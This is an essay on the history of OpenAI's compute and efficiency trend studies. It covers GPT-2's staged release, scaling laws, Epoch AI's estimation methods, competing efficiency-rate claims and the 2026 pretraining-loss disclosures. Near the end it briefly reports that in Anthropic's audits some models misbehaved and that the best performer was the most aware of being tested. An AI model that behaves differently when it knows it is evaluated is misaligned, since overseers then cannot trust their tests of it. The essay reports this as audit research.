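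OpenAI first restricted publication under its Charter in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It cited the Charter to explain why it was releasing only a much smaller version, and it also withheld the training data and code. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam.

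OpenAI then began what became known as a staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and then the full model nine months after the first. Between releases, four partner institutions studied matters such as how well people and software could detect the model's writing, while OpenAI monitored online forums for signs of misuse. It found some discussion of misuse but little sign that anyone was carrying it out.

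Researchers disagreed about the decision. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, called it the end of the company's "love affair with open source". Another essay, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, defended it, arguing that AI research could not continue sustainably unless developers considered misuse.

Misuse and racing are different worries, but OpenAI did hope that its release strategy for GPT-2 would limit how many organisations could reproduce the model at first, which would have slowed some rivals down. Researchers at Brown University soon published a similar model. A student in Munich also planned to publish a copy, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that OpenAI could no longer rely on obscurity, because it had already described and released the smaller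 versions, and motivated people could reproduce the rest. Obscurity would protect the compute chart even less, because anyone willing to do the arithmetic could rebuild it from published papers.

In the part of the GPT-2 announcement explaining why it was withholding the model, OpenAI also urged governments to measure how AI's capabilities were progressing, partly so that labs could make better decisions about what to publish. Hernandez helped write the update OpenAI added to the announcement that May, so he had taken part in the company's best-known decision to hold something back. A year later, he published the efficiency study and opened a public tracker.

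### The recipe OpenAI published anyway

If fear of a race had governed what the Foresight team published, its scaling research should have been the first thing to go. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a formula for how a language model's error falls as training compute rises:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here L is the model's error in predicting text, C is the optimally allocated training compute, and C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much compute multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, an 11% drop. The relationship held over eight orders of magnitude.

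Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide compute between model size and data. The best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27, where C is compute, so a developer with ten times more compute should train a model about 5.4 times larger on about 1.9 times more text. They found that a model's shape, such as its number of layers, hardly matters over a wide range, which saves a competitor from searching for the right one.

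A rival could learn from the 2018 chart that other labs were spending more, but not how much its own models would improve if it did the same. The GPT-3 paper followed in May 2020 and gave the model's size, its training compute and a long list of things it could do.

Later models suggest that OpenAI's competitors took a similar approach to scaling. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that the advice to grow models faster than data led to large models such as GPT-3. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports that GPT-3 was trained on about 1.7 tokens of text per parameter and Google's PaLM, two years later, on about 1.44. Both ratios are close to what Kaplan and colleagues recommended. Google may have reached its ratio through its own experiments, but OpenAI's recommendation was publicly available.

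The recipe also turned out to waste compute. In 2022 DeepMind researchers published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which favour smaller models and more data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that following them would have let a developer match a model of PaLM's size with about a quarter of the compute. So OpenAI's paper probably encouraged competitors to build very large models but also led them to use more compute than necessary on each one, which makes its net effect on the pace of progress harder to judge.

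Amodei and Brown, who each co-wrote one of the trend analyses, also co-wrote the scaling paper, which came out a few months before the efficiency study. A team worried mainly about helping competitors would hardly have published a guide to training language models and then stopped updating a table about image classifiers. The scaling research also continued after the tracker stopped.

Hernandez's own remarks also count against this explanation. In May 2020 Koehler raised the concern that people who went to work on AI chips might speed up progress and leave less time to make AI safe. He answered that a similar argument would count against most AI research. He told Koehler and colleagues that a world able to coordinate on slowing AI down "sounds amazing" but seemed so far away that he didn't generally take it into account. He called this a reflexive response, and they were discussing careers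 in hardware, not publishing. Still, he did more work on the series than anyone else, and his answers don't suggest that he was about to end it for fear of a race.

Some of his colleagues thought faster progress early on could be safer. Paul Christiano, who led another of OpenAI's safety teams, later recalled a common argument there about "hardware overhang", which held that if AI developed slowly while chips kept improving, someone could eventually scale up very suddenly, with more disruptive results. People who believed this had less reason to worry that a chart would make some spending happen sooner.

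The explanation would be more plausible if attitudes at OpenAI changed after GPT-3. Hao reports that Amodei wanted the company to scale up its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, which would give OpenAI a longer lead. Someone who thinks this way might well come to regret publishing anything that helps rivals catch up. But the views of Amodei and his colleagues on the Foresight team about racing can't explain OpenAI's silence after they left unless the people who stayed shared those views.

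### Whether the papers drew competitors in

Critics in the AI safety community have since accused this group of speeding up the race it said it feared. They argue that the scaling laws and the GPT-3 paper drew attention to a method few others were pursuing at that scale, and explained how to copy it. The usual reply is that progress would have come anyway, because the Transformer was public, chips were getting cheaper and another lab would soon have tried the same thing.

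Hao's book has the most detailed evidence on this, and some of it supports the critics. Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at OpenAI, joined DeepMind in October 2019. Shortly afterwards he circulated a memo he had brought from OpenAI that argued for scaling up large language models. GPT-3 then led DeepMind to put more resources into scaling. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, urged his division to pool its compute and train one giant model. Researchers at Meta asked their managers for similar resources, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu took more interest in large models.

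But most of these companies' leaders were slow to act. Google's executives didn't adopt Dean's suggestion, and Meta's weren't interested. Hao concludes that other companies and investors did not put unlimited sums into scaling until ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and showed that it could make money. This counts against the reply that progress was inevitable, because the other labs had the papers for more than two years and mostly held back. It also counts against the idea that papers start races, because it took a successful product to persuade the people who controlled the budgets, even though the papers had already excited researchers.

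If a working GPT-3 didn't persuade Google's executives, a chart of training compute probably didn't either. There seems to be no comparable account of a rival lab changing its plans because of "AI and Compute" or "AI and Efficiency". Irving's memo also shows that a lab gains little from withholding a general idea when its staff can take it to their next job. By Hao's dates, Irving may well have brought the case for scaling to DeepMind before OpenAI published the scaling laws.

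Amodei's recollections partly support the critics. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that his group had been among the first to recognise scaling laws, in 2019 and 2020, and that he couldn't overemphasise how unlikely the idea had seemed. If he is right, publishing it revealed more than it would have if everyone had already half believed it. But he was describing the origins of his own company, and founders tend to overstate how early they were.

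### Anthropic's policy

By 2023 these people had put their worry about acceleration into writing. In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic said it generally didn't publish capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems better at any kind of task, because it didn't want to speed up progress. It still planned to share safety research. It said it had also held back the first version of Claude for this reason. It trained the model in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and began deploying it only when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

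In a forum discussion of the post *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter said an employee had told them that Anthropic wanted to stay near the front in capabilities, but not at the very front, to avoid accelerating a race. But the commenter thought Claude might have been ahead of other public models when it came out, and feared that OpenAI and Anthropic were speeding up AI development by competing with each other.

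Anthropic's definition of capabilities research includes work that makes large language models more efficient, but it doesn't obviously include measuring the whole field's efficiency gains. The efficiency tracker comes closer to fitting the definition, since it could have encouraged people to find ways to train with less compute. This is probably the best argument that race worries affected the series, but the tracker's targets were already years out of date. OpenAI also evidently had no lasting objection to such contests, because it ran Parameter Golf in 2026.

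Anthropic didn't treat compute trends as too dangerous to publish, either. In the same post that set out its publishing policy, it repeated the tenfold annual growth figure and called algorithmic progress exponential and faster than Moore's law. It also made a forecast, which the 2018 study had avoided. It expected the compute used to train the largest models to grow about 1,000-fold over the next five years, or roughly fourfold a year. It described its compute figures as best estimates but didn't explain how it had reached them, so readers couldn't check the calculation.

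## Whether outside groups made the work unnecessary

By 2023, Epoch AI, a research non-profit that Jaime Sevilla and six others had founded in 2022, was publishing compute figures and showing how it calculated them. If outsiders were willing and able to measure AI trends on a larger scale, OpenAI had less reason to keep doing it. Some OpenAI researchers had said from the start that they wanted others to take up this kind of measurement.

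### An example for governments to copy

In May 2020 Hernandez hoped that governments would make measurements like his team's, as Clark had long urged them to. On this reading, the two analyses were demonstrations. OpenAI had shown that a couple of people could do such a study and had published the method, so an agency with a permanent budget could continue the work.

But in the same answer to Koehler and colleagues, Hernandez said he thought it would be hard to get governments to research large-scale trends in AI, which takes a lot of expertise. "We can do that and give it to them," he said. So he expected his own team to keep doing the trend analyses. The idea of a handover fits the efficiency tracker better, since OpenAI had set it up for outsiders to add to.

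Clark made the full case for government measurement in August 2021, after he had left OpenAI, in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021). The paper distinguishes measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats a measurement so that people notice changes. By these definitions, OpenAI had measured compute and efficiency but had barely begun to monitor either.

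Their best precedent was facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project tested commercial systems from companies including IBM and Microsoft and found that they worked less well for some genders and skin tones. The project was run by a small team outside government and built on an earlier dataset from NIST, the US standards agency. It showed what to measure, and in 2019 NIST did so on a scale the team couldn't match, testing more than a hundred systems and producing 1,200 pages of technical analysis.

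Whittlestone and Clark cited "AI and Compute" as another measurement that governments could copy, since anyone can estimate a system's training compute from the paper about it. Officials would learn which researchers could afford large experiments and roughly what those experiments cost. If the cost of some kind of project rose ten to a hundred times, a government could fund at least a few academics to work at that scale. Heavy use of compute could also give early warning of who was about to release a very capable language model. One of their proposed pilot projects would track how much of the world's AI talent, data and computing power each developer controlled.

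Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to set the goals and keep the core data, while paying universities or companies for some of the work. One reason was that indexes run by think tanks or companies can be short-lived, because nobody has a mandate to keep them going. Amazon, for instance, ran a contest for warehouse robots for three years and dropped it after 2017. They understood that Amazon had hoped for faster progress. Their warning could also describe OpenAI's tracker, though they don't mention it.

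Their plan would not have solved the problem of secrecy. They wrote that governments would generally have no more access to a company's internal information than an ordinary customer. An agency with that access could have updated the compute chart in 2021, but it would have had no better figure for GPT-4 than anyone else outside OpenAI.

The handover is a poor explanation for why the series stopped, because there was nobody to hand it to. More than a year after the last change to the tracker, Whittlestone and Clark wrote that governments did not yet use measurements to govern AI in a systematic way. Official activity increased later, and in October 2024 Brundage urged Congress to give the US AI Safety Institute robust funding so that the government could think more clearly about AI policy. But *The Closing Window* (2026) still argues that governments should make developers report their systems'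 capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware. A lab that was only waiting for governments to take over would have had good reason to continue until they did.

Clark also had a way to publish measurements without waiting for a government. He co-authored the 2021 report of Stanford's AI Index, which gathers many kinds of data. That edition reported, for example, that computer vision accounted for 31.7% of AI preprints in 2020. By 2024 the index was also publishing estimates of model training costs, which it produced with Epoch AI.

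### From a spreadsheet to Epoch AI

Epoch AI grew out of a spreadsheet that listed more than a hundred AI systems and the number of parameters in each. Sevilla and Villalobos asked for help with it in *Parameter count of ML systems through time*. They chose parameters because these were easy to find, but said they would have liked to understand compute and dataset size better. They already knew of OpenAI's compute study and thanked Sastry, a co-author of its 2019 addendum, for his help.

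A reader replied that parameter counts can mislead because some models are sparse, meaning they use only a small fraction of their parameters on each input. The reader gave the example of a model with 1.3 trillion parameters that might use only about 20 billion at a time, whereas GPT-3 uses nearly all of its 175 billion. The reader suggested that plotting training compute instead would help correct for this.

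The group published a larger version, with 139 systems, in the summer of 2021. In *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, Sevilla (2021) invited more people to join and called the work a good first project for anyone interested in the subject. Sevilla asked volunteers to come to weekly meetings, read assigned papers and enter what they found in the spreadsheet.

This was a better way to recruit than OpenAI's. The efficiency tracker had depended on the few people who knew the details of record-setting systems, while Sevilla's spreadsheet grew with the help of people who needed only to be willing to read.

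That September, Lennart Heim published a first estimate of the compute trend from the group's data in *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021). He found a doubling time of 6.2 months across 45 systems released since 2012. He had spent about 300 hours on the project during a summer fellowship at Stanford, partly to find out whether this kind of research suited him. He described the published research on compute, spending and efficiency trends as minor and thought more work could quickly improve it. The main obstacle was a lack of data. Developers already rarely published how much compute they had used or what they had spent, a year and a half before OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4.

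The full study followed in February 2022 and found a doubling time of 5.7 months, compared with OpenAI's 3.4. Sevilla and colleagues also merged data, with permission, from three other projects that were collecting figures on AI models. Several groups were therefore starting this kind of work as OpenAI stopped.

The study's six authors were all among the seven founders of Epoch AI, and the seventh founder, Edu Roldán, was a software engineer. Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* dates the founding to April 2022. That June, Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues (2022) said in *Announcing Epoch* that they would investigate trends in machine learning and forecast the development of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. They planned to use data on these trends in their forecasting models, and to use the models to decide which trends were worth measuring.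 Hernandez had chosen his topics at OpenAI in much the same way.

Epoch AI soon had 13 staff, the equivalent of nine full-time, and $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy. Hernandez, who did most of OpenAI's measuring, had once advised Open Philanthropy, and he told Koehler and colleagues that people there thought forecasting AI was an especially useful thing for someone like him to do. Open Philanthropy had thus encouraged him and then paid for a larger team to do similar work.

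### A model with a gap in it

Epoch AI's founders have acknowledged that they built on OpenAI's work. In the summary of their 2022 study, Sevilla and colleagues wrote that Amodei and Hernandez had "laid the groundwork". Epoch AI's guide to the methods, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, is by its own description largely based on "AI and Compute".

They also gave the limits of OpenAI's study as a reason for doing their own. It had only about 15 data points and left out some of the most impressive recent models, such as GPT-3. They wrote that many analyses based on OpenAI's figure had overstated the speed of growth by about a factor of two. They criticized the study's size and age but not OpenAI's failure to update it.

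Sevilla and colleagues also chose systems differently. They looked for important systems rather than heavy users of compute, and counted a system as important if it had major historical influence, significantly improved on the best earlier results or had more than 1,000 citations. Their overall trend therefore depends less on a few record-breaking training runs, but it is a weaker guide to what the biggest spenders are doing.

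The founders do not describe a formal handover, but the groups were in friendly contact. As far as the public record shows, Sastry still worked at OpenAI when he helped with the spreadsheet, so at least one person there knew that someone else was continuing the work.

### Estimating what a lab doesn't disclose

Of OpenAI's two methods from 2018, Epoch AI prefers counting operations. For a language model that uses all of its parameters on every input, this reduces to a short formula:

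training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes through the data

The 6 is the 2 × 3 from OpenAI's formula. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers by 6 gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly the figure OpenAI published. The method also reproduces OpenAI's older estimates fairly well. For the original Transformer, Epoch AI gets 6.97 × 10^18 FLOP, or 0.081 petaflop/s-days, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 0.089.

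If a developer doesn't give the model's size or the amount of data, the next option is to work from the hardware. Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI introduced in June 2020, as its example. OpenAI wrote that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of 2,500 of Nvidia's V100 chips for one day. A V100 can do 125 trillion operations a second if it uses a compact 16-bit format for numbers. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI had used this format and that the chips had run at 30% of their peak speed:

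2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about 94 petaflop/s-days. Only the chip-days in this calculation came from OpenAI. Large training runs typically reach 30% to 50% of peak speed, so the true figure could easily be two-thirds higher.

The number format can matter more. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported training it on one V100 for a week but didn't give the format, which could change the estimate by a factor of four. In such cases Epoch AI looks at who trained the model and when. Students often leave the settings alone, and one described their approach as "I press the train button and wait", but Epoch AI assumes that a company training a large model will have used the fastest format.

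Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far off they could be. It gives a 90% probability that the true value is within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, 10 of a "likely" one and 31 of a "speculative" one. An estimate can still count as confident if the only guess it needs is how much of the chips' capacity was used. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run.

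These ranges are wide even for a trend this steep. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 3 equals about eight months of growth and a factor of 31 more than two years. When developers publish enough detail about their models, outsiders can match the accuracy that OpenAI aimed for in 2018. But developers now rarely publish that much about the models at the end of the trend line, which are the ones readers most want to know about.

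A larger dataset reduces the effect of random errors, since estimates that are too high and too low tend to cancel out, but it doesn't correct a bias that the estimates share. In December 2026, Anthropic wrote that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high. If such a bias is constant, the estimated growth rate will still be right, but if the bias grows as labs disclose less, the growth rate will be wrong too.

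Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* introduces an opinion piece, published in a computer science magazine, that calls on researchers to report consistently how much compute they use. This would make it easier to tell how much of AI's progress comes from scale and how much from new methods, the question OpenAI's two studies had together tried to answer.

### Efficiency took longer

Outsiders were slower to replace the efficiency study. In 2023, Hernandez cited newer doubling times of nine to twelve months. At those rates, efficiency would rise about 130-fold to 650-fold in seven years, compared with the 44-fold gain in his own study. *Algorithmic progress in language models* extended the subject beyond ImageNet in 2024.

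Epoch AI has continued to study algorithmic progress since then, with results that are harder to sum up as a single rate. In August 2025 it found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were as big an improvement as the Transformer on at least some benchmarks. That November, two of its writers warned that the debate about whether AI could rapidly speed up its own software progress rests on data and assumptions "shakier than most people realize". In their view, experiments were the best way to get better evidence. In February 2026 Epoch AI called algorithmic progress the least understood driver of AI progress.

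A large lab can pay for such experiments on language models more easily than a non-profit can. So outside groups had not made this half of OpenAI's work unnecessary, even six years later.

### Too late to stop the series

Sevilla's group released its parameter dataset 13 months after OpenAI last changed the tracker, and Epoch AI was founded nine months after that, so their work could not have been the reason OpenAI stopped updating it. The AI Index is older, but OpenAI still published its efficiency study in May 2020, when the index already existed.

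The outside work fits the dates much better as a reason OpenAI didn't start again than as a reason it stopped. Sevilla and colleagues published their study about three months before a third one from OpenAI would have been due, and it covered eight times as many systems as the 2018 chart. Anyone at OpenAI who proposed an update that spring would have had to explain what it would add. Sastry, the most likely person to propose one, had helped Sevilla's group.

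An update from OpenAI could still have added the company's own numbers. In September 2025 Epoch AI argued that GPT-5 had used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training and applied them to a smaller model. It expected GPT-6 to reverse this. The change was important to anyone following the trend, but they had to rely on an outside estimate when OpenAI could have settled the question by publishing the training compute for both models.

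OpenAI also doesn't usually stay out of an area just because others are working in it. It published GDPval in 2025 even though many groups test models from several developers, and it held Parameter Golf after MLCommons had run a public effort on training efficiency for five years. It seems to have had its own reasons for both, such as showing that its models are useful at work or finding people to hire. Outside competition probably mattered for the trend analyses only because OpenAI no longer had a comparable reason to publish them.

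### Who readers would believe

A more principled argument for leaving the work to outsiders is that people are more likely to believe them. When Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he wrote that AI was improving very quickly and policymakers needed to act more urgently, but that such claims are "often dismissed as hype when they come from industry". He thought people were right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake, and that the debate needed more independent voices. He also saw a "huge opportunity" for non-profits to assess and forecast AI progress, because commercial and academic incentives skewed the existing work.

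The argument has grown stronger as OpenAI has grown. A chart of rising compute that would look like research from a small lab looks like a sales pitch from a company raising money to buy chips, even if every number is right. OpenAI could reasonably conclude that policymakers would take the trend more seriously if they heard about it from someone else.

But there is no sign that OpenAI reached that conclusion. Brundage was explaining his own departure, four years after the series ended, and he was writing about claims that AI is advancing fast, not about counts of arithmetic operations. People seem to have mostly believed OpenAI's figures. Carey and Garfinkel built on the 2018 measurement while questioning what it meant, and Sevilla's group broadly confirmed it for the years it covered.

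Readers could check most of the 2018 chart themselves, but they could check entries on OpenAI's recent models only if the company disclosed the details behind them. In that sense, secrecy has damaged the company's credibility on this subject as well as its ability to publish.

Brundage acknowledged that independence also had a drawback, since he expected to lose access to some information about the most advanced systems. But he thought enough was public to justify a sense of urgency, and added that there wasn't a large gap between what the labs had and what anyone could use. His reasoning works for measuring what AI can do, because anyone can test a released model, but not for measuring training compute or efficiency, because nobody can find out how a model was trained just by using it.

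Outsiders have found ways around some of this. Epoch AI interviewed 18 people at start-ups and leading labs for a January 2026 guide to the practice environments developers use to train models. It has also used the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to look for signs that AI is speeding up the company's engineers. The share of working days on which contributors added code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. But interviews depend on people being willing to talk, and OpenAI could stop publishing the code.

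Money can also compromise an outside group. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments didn't measure AI, companies would probably pay for measurement that served narrow commercial interests. Epoch AI's first large grant came from Open Philanthropy, so they were wrong about who would first pay for a successor to OpenAI's compute chart. But a group that estimates the labs' training compute already depends on them for information, and if it later came to depend on them for income too, its figures would be open to the same suspicion as OpenAI's own.

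## What later figures from the labs show about the reasons

The leading labs kept making claims about trends after OpenAI's series ended. In 2025 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI quoted yearly rates for efficiency and cost, mostly without data. In late 2026 both companies published measurements of their own models and explained why. These examples show what a lab will publish while it is competing hard, so they can help test whether commercial pressure alone ended the series. They don't show what anyone at OpenAI was thinking in 2020.

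### Amodei's new efficiency rate

Amodei repeated the 2020 efficiency result in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that his team at OpenAI had found that efficiency improved about 1.68 times a year, which is equivalent to the 16-month doubling time (2^(12/16) ≈ 1.68). He thought progress had probably sped up a lot since then and wrote, "I'd guess the number today is maybe ~4x/year", which would mean efficiency doubles every six months.

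Amodei gave little support for the new figure. He linked to one other estimate and described the kinds of improvement involved. He said every leading company regularly finds small improvements that save a factor of about 1.2, sometimes ones that save a factor of 2, and very occasionally one that saves a factor of 10. He didn't name any of Anthropic's own. He said Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train but declined to give an exact figure. Anthropic presumably had much better data than he shared.

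The two rates may also measure slightly different things. The 2020 rate was for image classifiers, while Amodei was writing about language models. He noted that the older figure left out improvements in hardware and in how efficiently software uses it. If his guess includes those, part of the increase comes from counting more kinds of improvement.

The essay was about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose V3 model nearly matched the best American models and reportedly cost $6 million to train. Amodei wanted to show that this didn't weaken the case for keeping advanced chips out of China. At the rate he estimated, a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should by then have become three or four times cheaper to train. He judged V3 to be worse by about a factor of two, so a cost eight times lower would have been normal.

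His argument depends on the higher rate. If Sonnet cost $30 million, which fits his description, V3 was five times cheaper, which is unremarkable if the trend predicts an eightfold saving. At the 2020 rate, the trend would have predicted only about a 3.4-fold saving (1.68 × 2), and DeepSeek would have been well ahead of it. So five years after the efficiency study, the rate of efficiency improvement still mattered in a policy dispute, and the public had only a guess at what it was.

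### Falling prices

A month later, Altman's *Three Observations* (2025) said that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. He gave one example, a fall of about 150-fold in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Over 15 to 18 months, that is roughly 28-fold to 55-fold a year, which is faster than the tenfold rate he stated.

Amodei had made a similar comparison with the same starting model and nearly the same dates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks and cost about a tenth as much to use, which means the price fell by a factor of about six a year. The two chief executives' examples differ by a factor of 15 because they chose different models for the end point.

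In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* raised the rate to 40-fold a year, calling this "a reasonable estimate over the last few years". OpenAI gave no data or method and didn't mention Altman's lower figure. Over three years, tenfold a year compounds to 1,000-fold, while 40-fold a year compounds to 64,000-fold. The post also asked leading labs and governments for ongoing measurement of AI's effects on the world.

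Neither figure updates the 2020 study, because both measure the price of using a model, while the study measured the compute needed to train one. A customer pays the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses for a task. The price per token depends on the model's size, the cost of chips and the seller's profit margin, so a price war can lower it without any technical progress. A developer can also train a small model for much longer so that it can replace a large one, which lowers the price but may increase training compute.

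Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes. They calculated the cost of reaching a given benchmark score by multiplying archived token prices from April 2024 to October 2025 by the number of tokens each model used. That cost fell about fivefold to tenfold a year. They then looked only at models that anyone can download and run, since competition leaves sellers of these little room for a markup, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. They attributed the remaining decline, about threefold a year, to better algorithms.

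A 40-fold fall is possible for some levels of ability. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied a wider market of 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers and found that prices adjusted for quality roughly halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell.

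Altman had a commercial reason to mention the price trend. He concluded from his three observations that there was no reason for investment in AI to stop growing exponentially in the near future. Prices are also safe to quote, since OpenAI's competitors can read them on its website. His essay is therefore weak evidence about secrecy, because it shows only that OpenAI would discuss a trend when this revealed no secrets.

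### A sixfold estimate from outside

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, came much closer to repeating the 2020 measurement for language models. Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so they combined 38 of them into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

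They then related capability to training compute F:

C = k ln(F) + b

The constant k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

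The estimate is very uncertain because k is uncertain. One family of Meta's models gives fourfold a year and another gives 20-fold, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16-fold to 60-fold by following the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far.

| Source | Yearly factor | What it measures | Support |
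|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | 1.68 | Compute to train image classifiers | Retrained networks |
| Amodei, January 2025 | 4 | Cost of training language models | A guess and a link |
| Altman, February 2025 | 10 | Price of using AI | One pair of models |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | 40 | Cost of a given level of AI | None |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | 6 (1 to 50) | Compute to train language models | Published method and code |

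Amodei's guess, which implies a halving time of six months, is well within the range of outside estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares it with an Epoch AI estimate, which gives eight months, and with the threefold rate from Gundlach and colleagues, which gives seven and a half. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running models, while the other two figures concern training.

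Google DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main competitors, paid for the research behind the Rosetta Stone paper and employed two of its five authors. The paper used an outside group's data to analyze trends across the whole field, and was released with its code. DeepMind's support for it is difficult to reconcile with the idea that competition rules out such studies. OpenAI could presumably have arranged something similar at any point after 2022.

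### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which shows the trend in pretraining loss across 13 of its own models going back to GPT-3.5. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed that labs use this measure to set common limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and behave as an assistant. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that a model's loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. OpenAI measured this on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. GPT-4o's loss was 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra's was 0.761, so the typical probability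 for the right token (the geometric mean) rose from about 40% to 47%.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. They wrote the paper for METR with Tom Cunningham, a former OpenAI economist.

Pachocki's post contains the most direct statement on record of how OpenAI weighs such a release. He wrote that the decision "took some consideration" because "it gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed that. So OpenAI regards trend figures as commercially sensitive, and it will release them anyway for a policy purpose it considers important enough. The post doesn't show whether anyone made the same calculation in 2020, when the figures came mostly from other people's papers.

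The curve doesn't revive the old series, because it covers only one company. It also plots performance without training compute, the only one of the two that OpenAI charted in 2018. Raschka called the release rare transparency but still wanted the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape might be an artefact of the measurement, and that OpenAI admitted it had tested the models on only a small amount of text. Mowshowitz thought an artefact unlikely, and called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures.

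### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic did so twelve days later. The figures came from Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and a former member of OpenAI's Foresight team. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) noted that labs rarely share this kind of data and said he was "responding in kind".

The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reproduced the figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*. Loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and then to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. An unreleased model from November 2026 reached 0.225. These figures are on a different scale from OpenAI's, so outsiders cannot combine the two curves into a trend for the field.

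Unreleased models, which the public can't test, account for nearly half of the curve's latest improvement. From April to November 2026, loss fell by 0.025 if you include them and by 0.013 if you count only released models.

Kaplan considered loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit on its own. It misses everything that models gain from reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's own models show when Kaplan sets their loss beside their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities:

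| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Customers don't pay for low loss, so developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing how they end a training run. A cap on pretraining might also push labs towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan thought riskier. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, the ones with stronger pretraining misbehaved less. Kaplan called this preliminary and noted that the best performer was also the most aware of being tested.

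He proposed keeping loss as an early warning and also tracking several other measures, including capability scores and how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the labs would check them.

### Under 10^26 operations

Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. Public estimates of their training compute had therefore typically been too high.

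In the units of OpenAI's 2018 study, 10^26 operations is about 1.2 million petaflop/s-days. The study's trend line, extended straight, reaches that level in about June 2020. Most of the Claude models of 2026 therefore used less compute than the trend implied for the largest run of mid-2020.

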